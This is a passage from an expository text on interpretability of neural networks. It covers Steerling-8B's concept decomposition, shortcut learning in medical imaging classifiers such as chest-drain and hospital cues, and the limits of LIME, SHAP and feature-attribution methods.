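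Suppose the token "goal" scores 7.0, the sum of 3.6 from a concept for football, 0.5 from one for sports reporting, 2.4 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Setting the football concept to zero and holding the other terms fixed lowers the score by exactly 3.6. The prediction depends on how the tokens' scores compare, so the football concept favours "goal" only to the extent that it adds more to "goal" than to the alternatives.

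The exact sum is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ε is defined as the difference between h and the other two parts, so the three parts would add up to h whatever the activations were. If every concept were at zero, the remainder would supply all 7.0. To reduce the model's reliance on the remainder, Madsen and colleagues randomly drop it during training and train the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones leave out.

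They also train the named activations to match the labels. A label records only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the concept loss uses the probability that at least one token expresses it, 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…, where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations on each token. Three tokens with activations of 0.5 give the passage a probability of 0.875. To limit leakage, training sometimes replaces the model's activations with the labels, as independent training does for birds. The probability of a replacement fell from 1 to 0.5 over the main training run.

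The developers report that concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the prediction. They compute this share from the absolute sizes of the three terms, counting named and unnamed concepts together. In the example above, the share would be 6.5 / 7.0, or 93 per cent, although named concepts supply only 4.1 / 7.0, or 59 per cent. The reported figure is therefore an upper limit on the share from named concepts. The developers kept the remainder because performance dropped sharply when they removed it from a smaller model.

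### The cost in performance

When it released the model, Guide Labs reported in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that it performed within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Madsen and colleagues later reported that it came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ from Steerling-8B in their data and architecture, so the comparison cannot show how much predicting through concepts reduces performance.

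A better test compares families of smaller models with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of training computation. Madsen and colleagues found that the module changed the relation between computation and error by a small, fixed amount. But the smallest models are a poor guide to larger ones, because the module makes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million weights and only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. A formula fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

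### Whether interpretability improves with scale

The developers also claim that larger training runs make such models more interpretable. They measured four quantities in the small models and fitted two formulas to each, one using only the amount of computation and the other using the number of weights and training tokens.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted from computation | Predicted from weights and tokens | Steerling-8B |
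|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting concepts | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed concepts | lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Share through all concepts | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it favours (1 to 5) | higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

All four measures improved with computation among the small models, but the results of extrapolating to Steerling-8B were mixed. Madsen and colleagues describe its overlap as better than predicted. That is true of the first formula, but the overlap was about two and a half times worse than the second formula predicted, and the second had fitted the small models more closely. During Steerling-8B's training, the match between names and tokens peaked in the first third and then declined. The overlap rose sharply in the last third, which the developers attribute to their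 training schedule.

Another language model judged how well the names matched the tokens, and none of the four measures tests whether a person can use the concepts to predict what the network will do.

### One outside test

*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable, but reports no test of it. The only independent experiment on the model so far appears to be in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), where Basu, Patel and colleagues gave it 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. It detected 51 of the hazards, while Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model tuned to follow instructions, detected 65.

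The group then tried to correct Steerling-8B's mistakes by adjusting its concepts. In the cases doctors wrote for the study, the model had missed 85 hazards and caught 47. Setting the concepts linked to each type of hazard to zero fixed 17 of the misses but lost 25 of the correct detections. Setting randomly chosen concepts to zero fixed 26 and lost 29, and the difference was not statistically significant. Setting the hazard concepts to a high level taken from cases the model had caught fixed 19 and lost 24.

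This is a poor result for a model whose makers present its concepts as controls, but the experiment has limits. Basu and colleagues describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, but only about 8 per cent are. They also seem to have generated the model's answers with some randomness in the wording, so some answers may have changed for that reason alone. And no doctor checked which concepts were wrong in a given case, as Koh's radiologist would.

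The developers had found a related weakness. When they tried to steer the model towards a concept at the end of its main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly they steered. They attributed this to the lack of steering during training and added steering in a later stage.

### Before the concepts

Steerling-8B's sum has the same form as the pneumonia model's, but its inputs are activations that a network with about eight billion weights computed from the text, rather than measured facts such as a patient's age. A reader can see that the football concept added 3.6 to "goal", but not how the network computed that concept's activation.

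Madsen and colleagues partly help by estimating how much each input token affects a score, compared with a blank in its place. Blanks are a fair comparison for this model because they appeared in its inputs throughout training. The estimate identifies the words that mattered, but not the rule that turned them into a concept. The developers claim only that the model can be used to answer specific questions about its outputs, not that a person could understand the whole network.

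## Medical image classifiers that read the hospital and the chest drain

Even when people cannot read a network's rule, they can learn about it by choosing inputs and comparing the outputs. Some of the best-documented cases come from hospitals. An X-ray contains traces of the machine that took it and of any treatment the patient has already had, and a network may learn these more easily than the signs of disease. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data but has no proper connection with what the label stands for, and shortcut learning is training that leaves a network dependent on such a cue. Every copy of a network will probably learn a strong shortcut, unlike the weaknesses that varied among the 50 copies of ResNet-50.

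### One pneumonia detector, three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained versions of DenseNet-121, a standard image network, to detect pneumonia, using X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table gives each version's AUC on X-rays not used to train it.

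| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained on one hospital's X-rays did significantly worse at the other. Their lower scores in Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The network trained on both sources had the highest score, 0.931, but it scored only 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone.

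A classifier can score higher on pooled X-rays from two hospitals than on either hospital's X-rays alone, because pooling adds comparisons between patients from different hospitals. At Mount Sinai 34.2 per cent of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2 per cent at NIH, so roughly 92 per cent of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai and roughly 80 per cent of the other X-rays came from NIH. Suppose we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, and guess that the Mount Sinai patient is the one with pneumonia. The guess is right for about 73 per cent of pairs and wrong for about 2 per cent. In the remaining 25 per cent both patients come from the same hospital, so the guess is a tie and gets half credit. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, which ignores the image.

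To catch 95 per cent of the pneumonia cases, the network trained on both sources had to flag 29 per cent of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77 per cent at Indiana. It was still the best of the three networks at Indiana, so the extra training data probably helped, but its score of 0.931 on the pooled test was a poor guide to its performance there.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital system was right for 99.95 per cent of the NIH X-rays and 99.98 per cent of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the token was not necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent confidence.

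Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network sorted 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai into ward and emergency department images without an error. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent), so the make of the machine was correlated with the diagnosis.

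### Changing the mix of patients

This evidence doesn't prove that the pneumonia detector used the hospital as a cue, so Zech and colleagues tested for it. They built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Five per cent of the patients in every set had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
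|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from its own hospitals. As the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals grew, its scores rose on new patients from those hospitals and fell in Indiana. Since the researchers changed nothing else on purpose, the network must have been relying to some extent on which hospital an image came from. The margins of error on the Indiana scores are wide (about 0.09 either way), so the order of the lower four is uncertain, but all four were significantly below the matching scores at the network's own hospitals.

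The real gap between the hospitals may also come partly from labelling. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. The detector may therefore have learned differences in how cases were labelled as well as differences between patients.

### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

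A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In the NIH collection, patients who already have a drain have the same pneumothorax label as patients who have yet to receive one.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on these images. A radiologist in the group reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then checked the positive test cases for drains and found them in 80 per cent. The network's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

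Patients without a drain need the diagnosis most, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. As with the asthmatic patients in the pneumonia records, past treatment had shaped the data, and a held-out test set from the same collection had the same distortion. Testing at another hospital would probably not expose the problem, since hospitals everywhere use drains. Zech and colleagues warned that a network relying on such a cue might generalise well and still be of little use to a doctor.

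Other studies have found the same pattern. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a network scored 0.81 overall, 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) investigated why detectors of collapsed lung had performed differently for men and women. Drains were not equally common in the two sexes, and once the researchers equalised their frequency in the test set, the difference was no longer significant. An auditor who had split the results only by sex would have found a real gap and might have blamed the patients' anatomy rather than the drains.

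A gap between groups only suggests that the network relies on drains. Some collapsed lungs may have no drain because they are small, and small ones are harder to see, so a network that ignored drains might also do worse on them.

### How to test for a suspected cue

These studies, taken together, suggest a procedure that anyone with access to a classifier and suitable images can follow.

1. List the cues that might accompany the disease without being part of it, such as a drain, a hospital, a scanner, a text marker or the patient's sex. Doctors and technicians who know how staff took the images will think of more than engineers will.
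2. Split the test set by cue and disease together, and score each group separately.
3. Test the classifier at sites that supplied none of its training data.
4. Change the cue and keep the disease the same, for example by editing the drain out of the picture.
5. Compare the results with what a classifier that ignored the cue would produce.

The invented numbers below show why the second step needs both divisions. Suppose a collapsed-lung detector reads 1,000 X-rays.

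| Group (invented numbers) | Patients | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| No collapsed lung, drain | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 880 | 864 | 98% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The detector is right for 95 per cent of patients and catches 82 of the 100 collapsed lungs, but it misses 14 of the 20 untreated ones and raises a false alarm for 16 of the 20 patients who have a drain for some other reason. A rule that diagnosed a collapsed lung whenever there was a drain, and only then, would classify 960 patients correctly, ten more than the detector.

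Splitting the test set quickly leaves few cases in each group. A result of 6 out of 20 untreated cases is compatible with a true rate between about 12 and 54 per cent. Splitting by disease and five yes-or-no cues gives 64 groups, and many would be almost empty in a typical test set.

The fourth step gives the most direct evidence, because the two pictures differ only in the cue. It works best for an object in one place, such as a tube. A scanner's signature may be spread over the whole picture, so researchers can't simply erase it. They can instead change the mix of patients in the training data, as Zech and colleagues did, but this shows how a training procedure behaves and gives less evidence about a classifier already in use.

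Few developers even reach the third step. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images. They could confirm an independent test on outside data in 173 of them (24.5 per cent).

### Information a network holds and information it uses

Researchers can also look for the cue inside the network with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal values. They freeze the network's weights, run labelled images through it, record the values at some layer, and train the probe to predict, say, the scanner from those values. If the probe succeeds, the values at that layer contain information about the scanner.

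*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) examined a network that sorts fetal ultrasound images into four standard views (head, abdomen, femur and thorax) with an AUC of 0.996. The network was not trained to recognise scanners, but a probe on its last layer predicted which model of scanner had taken the image with an AUC of 0.914.

The classifier may still not use the scanner information that the probe detects. Suppose the last layer has only two values, a and b. The network's score for "head" is 3a, and the probe's score for one of the scanners is 2b. The probe works because b differs between scanners, but changing b does not affect the score for "head". The two sets of weights, (3, 0) and (0, 2), are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, is 0.

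The researchers compared the real network's weights for the four views with its weights for the scanners and found them about as similar as weights for unrelated tasks. When they rebuilt the training set so that most images of each view came from a single scanner, the similarity rose, as expected if the network had started to use the scanner as a cue.

This is good evidence, but it covers only the last layer. The comparison would miss a network that could use information about the scanner earlier, while computing a. The values a and b may also rise and fall together in real images, in which case the score for "head" would carry information about the scanner regardless of the directions of the weights.

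Zech's network for identifying hospitals is even weaker evidence. It was separate from the pneumonia detector, so its success shows that the X-rays contain information about the hospital, but not whether the detector extracted it. In that study, only the experiment with the five patient mixes bears on whether the detector used this information.

A probe can also mislead by missing a concept that the model still represents. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained image networks to stop relying on an unwanted concept. Some methods left the concept in a form that a simple probe missed and a more flexible one recovered. They also point out that it is often harmless for a model to represent a piece of information. A program that screens job applications can harmlessly represent the applicant's gender, so long as its decision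 would be the same if the gender were different. Testing this requires changing the input or the internal value and watching the output, which a probe does not do.

### Tissue slides from 34 medical centres

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Laboratories stain and scan their slides differently, so a slide's appearance indicates where it came from, much as an X-ray's does. Developers now often start from a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on many such images, and build classifiers on its internal values. A shortcut in the foundation model could pass to every classifier built on it.

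*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten pathology foundation models and found that their internal values predicted the medical centre more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports 93 to 99 per cent accuracy in predicting the centre for all but one model. This centre information also affected classification. When classifiers built on the models got the type of cancer wrong, it was because they confused the image with images of other classes from the same centre.

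A later benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Its robustness index measures how far the similarity between images' internal values follows biology rather than the medical centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 and that none was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to do better. Standardising stain colours and adjusting the internal values for each centre did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres, even when combined.

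Further training may help more. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it raised the index of every model tested by between 0.048 and 0.366, with results tending towards about 0.9, and the models lost little of their ability to tell the classes apart. But the index describes how a model arranges its information, so a hospital that buys a classifier built on one of these models would still need to test it on its own slides.

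### Correcting for the drain

There are several ways to reduce the influence of an identified cue, and Kina and Petersen (2026) chose an unusually simple one in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They first trained a DenseNet on data in which three quarters of the collapsed lungs came with a drain and three quarters of the other cases came without. The network's AUC was 0.995 on test images where every collapsed lung had a drain and no other case did, but 0.226 on images where this pairing was reversed.

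In about 77 per cent of pairs, then, the network gave a higher risk to a patient with a drain and no collapsed lung than to a patient with an untreated collapsed lung. Poor picture quality or small, subtle collapses could lower the score to 0.5. For the score to fall so far below 0.5, the network must have been using something in the images that tended to make it rank patients without a collapsed lung above patients with one.

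Kina and Petersen argue that the network had, in a sense, learned the correct risks. In its training data, a collapsed lung was more common in patients with a drain, and ordinary training matches predictions to the rate in each group. They therefore convert each patient's risk to what it would have been if the disease had been equally common with and without a drain.

Suppose that 75 per cent of patients with a drain and 25 per cent of those without one have a collapsed lung. The network gives a patient with a drain a risk of 0.6 and a patient without one a risk of 0.4. The first patient's odds are 1.5 to 1, down from 3 to 1 for all patients with a drain, so the rest of the X-ray has halved them. The second patient's odds are about 0.67 to 1, up from 0.33 to 1 for all patients without a drain, so the rest of the X-ray has doubled them. If both patients started from even odds, the same evidence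 would give risks of 0.33 and 0.67, and the patient without a drain would rank higher.

Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve for each group, which brought the AUC to 0.73 on both sets of images. The AUC fell from 0.995 on the first set because the corrected scores could no longer benefit from the drain. The rise on the second set shows that the network had also learned real signs of disease, which the drain had obscured. This correction beat the other methods they tried on the same network, including several that retrain it to ignore the drain.

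The test set had only 100 images, and the drain labels came from another, imperfect classifier, whose uncertain cases the researchers discarded. Applying the correction also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Because the correction normally keeps the order of patients within each group, it cannot improve the ranking among patients without a drain, though it can change how many of them cross the alarm threshold. In an emergency department, nearly all patients with a suspected collapsed lung have no drain.

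Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared methods for reducing shortcut learning during training. On chest X-rays, the cue they suspected the network might use was the patient's sex. The best results came from balancing the training data between the groups and forcing the network to represent disease and the cue in separate parts of its internal values. This too requires someone to identify the cue beforehand and label it in the training images.

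### Cues that nobody thought to vary

Passing such tests shows that a classifier does not depend much on the cues people tried. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find more cues, each with a gap. One is for experts to list the important subgroups in advance and label them all. This revealed that a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 caught 98.1 per cent of fractures overall but only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones. The method misses any subgroup that the experts leave out.

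An expert can instead look through the mistakes for a pattern, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains. Drains are easy to see, though, and he might well have missed a rare subgroup or a faint difference in how a machine processes its images.

The remaining option is to have a program search for such failures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the test images by their internal values in the network and compared the groups' error rates. Among the images of collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17 per cent of a group with many errors and 84 per cent of a group with few, so a person examining these groups would probably have spotted the cause. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method produced groups that hardly differed in the features the researchers already knew to matter.

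*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures. Training encourages a network to discard differences that don't matter for its task, so its internal values may be similar for images that differ in one of those ways, even when the difference causes errors. Splitting the data by recorded attributes doesn't reveal these errors if nobody recorded the relevant attribute.

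Some newer methods search with less guidance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) deals with cues that people cannot see, such as whatever reveals a patient's sex in a brain scan. It compares which regions of the image matter to the classifier under test, to one trained on balanced data and to one trained to predict the patient's sex. If the tested classifier's ranking of regions resembles that of the sex predictor, it is probably using the same cue. The method can locate such a cue, but someone still has to suspect that sex is involved.

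Fel and colleagues automate more of the search. They break a network's internal values into many components, use an automatic procedure to identify the spurious ones in a collection of chest X-rays, and train the network not to rely on them. In a setting where a misleading cue accompanied the disease, they report ceiling accuracy even for the worst-performing group. This is encouraging, but a result on one known cue doesn't show how many unknown cues the search would miss. Deciding whether a component reflects the disease or its treatment also takes medical knowledge beyond the images.

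The labels may also be wrong. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that software extracted the NIH collection's labels from radiologists' reports without anyone checking each image, and that some images taken after treatment are labeled positive. Its tests therefore include a second collection in which a radiologist outlined every collapsed lung. Labeling errors can be mistaken for failures of the network on a group of patients, and vice versa.

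### Whether tested outcomes are enough

Doctors already use many treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and convincing theories of how a treatment ought to work have often misled them. The philosopher Alex John London drew on this history in 2019 to argue that careful testing of accuracy for a stated use deserves more weight than explanations do, and that a general preference for explainable systems could harm patients if the opaque ones are more accurate.

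The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening is the kind of evidence he has in mind. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to one in which an AI system rated each mammogram's risk and radiologists read most of them once and the highest-risk ones twice. The AI procedure found more cancers with much less reading. Results published in 2026 added that cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. Counting these later cancers helps check whether the system missed dangerous ones, since it could have raised the number found by picking up harmless ones.

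Nobody had to know which features of a mammogram the system used. If it had relied on a shortcut that made the procedure miss many dangerous tumours, those tumours should have shown up as later cancers. The evidence covers one system working with radiologists in one country's screening programme, and a new scanner or software update would weaken that evidence. A trial average can also hide a small group for whom the system does badly, as the figure of 0.87 hid poor performance on untreated lungs. London could fairly reply that a good trial of a collapsed-lung detector would enrol patients who have not yet had a drain, but someone has to realise that these patients need to be included.

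Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, defends opaque models on other grounds. She thinks the usual obstacle to understanding the world through such a model is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models, which she calls link uncertainty. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of moles, and dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical problems from health records. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which are routine for diabetes and so reveal little. The third predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, where grooming and the choice of picture can indicate a person's orientation without explaining its causes.

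Sullivan argues that if the three are equally opaque but we learn different amounts from them, opacity cannot be what limits understanding. She accepts that we would learn very little from a model if we knew only its inputs and outputs, and she expects researchers to check roughly what a network responds to.

That check matters more to the argument than Sullivan suggests. Radiologists know how a collapsed lung looks on an X-ray about as well as dermatologists know how melanoma looks, but the detectors still learned to rely on chest drains. Achara and colleagues cite work showing that some skin classifiers similarly exploit the ink marks surgeons draw on the skin. Strong evidence about how a disease looks does not show that a particular network relies on that appearance. Sullivan is right that this is missing evidence, and tests on an opaque network could in principle supply it. But the evidence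 is missing in large part because the network is opaque. Anyone could have found a rule about drains by reading a readable model, whereas the detector's reliance on them went unnoticed until a radiologist went through its mistakes.

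## The husky and wolf classifier and explanations made after training

People can test for a shortcut only if they already suspect it. Post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, seem to avoid this problem because they point to the parts of an input that a prediction depended on. The most common kind, feature attribution, gives each input feature a share of the output. Its best-known demonstration used photographs of wolves and huskies.

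### Twenty-seven students and a bad classifier

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a logistic regression on values from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

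Twenty-seven graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the other two misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photographs with explanations marking the patches that had counted most towards each prediction, and asked again.

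| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a likely cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. Nearly half the students had guessed that snow was the cue before they saw the explanations, helped by two mistakes that strongly suggested it.

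### How LIME builds an explanation

The explanations came from a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It assumes that a complicated function may look simple near a particular case, and it approximates the function there with a short weighted sum. For a photograph, it works as follows.

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
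3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to "wolf".
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ is a width that the user chooses.
5. Select a handful of patches and fit a weighted sum that predicts the recorded probabilities, so that errors on close copies cost more.

The weights that LIME fits are the explanation. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any model that answers queries, even one whose internals are secret.

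Suppose a lending model with two yes/no features scores an applicant 0.1 if she has neither a steady job nor a long credit history, 0.3 if she has only the job, 0.2 if she has only the history and 0.8 if she has both. The applicant whose score we want to explain has both. If her own case has a weight of 1, the cases with one feature removed have 0.5 and the case with both removed has 0.25, the best-fitting sum has a coefficient of 0.47 for the job and 0.37 for the history. If all four cases count equally, the coefficients are 0.40 and 0.30. As σ shrinks and only the nearest cases count, they approach 0.60 and 0.50, which are the drops in score from removing one feature at a time.

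The answers differ because the job and the history count for more together than separately, and a weighted sum can't represent that interaction. A LIME explanation therefore depends on the choice of σ as well as on the classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues also note that no set of patches can explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", since the tint is everywhere. A model may be far from linear even near the case being explained, so they suggest measuring how well LIME's weighted sum fits the altered copies and showing the user that figure. They tested LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any case, so the features it should find were known. It found more than 90 per cent of them on average.

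### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid the choice of σ by using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. A feature's Shapley value is the change in score when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features.

In the lending model, the job adds 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 if it comes first and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.4. The history adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3. The two shares add up to 0.7, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

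In another model, the job always adds 0.4 and the history always adds 0.3. Its Shapley values are the same, but the two models give very different outputs for people with only one of the two features.

| Applicant has | Score, joint-effect model | Score, additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Job only | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| History only | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of the job | 0.4 | 0.4 |
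| Shapley value of the history | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Lundberg and Lee brought these values into wide use with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the method SHAP. They showed that, among explanations that add up a share for each feature that is present, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares plus a baseline must equal the model's output. A feature that doesn't differ from the baseline must get zero. If a feature's contribution is at least as large in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, its share must also be at least as large in the first model.

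These shares are unique only after someone has chosen how to score a case with missing features, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. A model that expects 23 inputs won't run on two, so SHAP typically fills the gaps with values from other cases, and different ways of filling them give different shares. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features, since thirty features have more than a billion subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, meaning no known fast method works for every model. Kernel SHAP, the standard approximation for an arbitrary model, fits a weighted sum as LIME does and assumes that the features are independent.

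### What the shares leave undetermined

The two lending models are typical of a much larger problem, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it gives the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way.

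An invented model that scores people on income alone illustrates the proof. The baseline is a person earning 60,000, and the applicant earns 30,000. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the score at 30,000 minus the score at 60,000.

| Model | Score at 29,000 | At 30,000 | At 31,000 | At 60,000 | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.20 | +0.30 |
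| Q | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.20 | +0.30 |
| R | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.80 | −0.30 |

A small raise helps the applicant under P and hurts her under Q, yet income gets the same attribution in both. P and R respond identically near her income but give it opposite attributions, because they differ at 60,000, which is far from any income she is asking about.

The general theorem is that a sufficiently rich class of models includes one for every combination of behaviour near the case and attribution value. Suppose somebody uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example whether its output rises or falls with income. Any rule for deciding has a sensitivity (how reliably it recognises models of one kind) and a specificity (how reliably it recognises models of the other kind), each measured on the model it handles worst. The theorem implies that the two sum to at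 most 1, which a coin toss achieves. A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that treated entry criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on survival.

The class must be "sufficiently rich", meaning that it contains models that behave in the specified way near the case and are free to bend elsewhere. The baseline must also include points outside that neighbourhood. Networks built from ReLU units, which output their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, can meet the requirement on the class because they can copy any function made of straight pieces. Linear models cannot meet it because they cannot bend. If the reader knew that the income model was a straight line, an attribution of +0.30 would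 show that the score falls by 0.01 for every extra thousand, and P would be impossible.

What someone can learn from an explanation thus depends on the hypothesis space, just as what Aldo's learner could infer from four days depended on the restriction to conjunctions. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could still be. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees as a class, and gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions. Even when a tree is small and easy to read, someone who had only its SHAP values could not rule out enough of the possible trees to make the remaining set less complex.

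A theorem about the worst model in a class may not describe the networks that training produces, which tend to be simpler. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved each feature up and down by a tenth of its range and recorded whether the output rose with the feature and whether it was unusually sensitive to the change. Predictions based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the output's response to a tiny change, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images. The image experiments treated each pixel as a feature, which is a harsh test of heat maps that people read by region.

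Their remedy is to query the model directly. Suppose that the output can't change faster than one unit per unit of a feature, and we want to know whether moving the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random queries would detect such a dependence about 92 per cent of the time. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features tested together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. The method is practical for a tag in the corner of an X-ray, provided someone has thought to test for it.

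### Cues that the user doesn't know about

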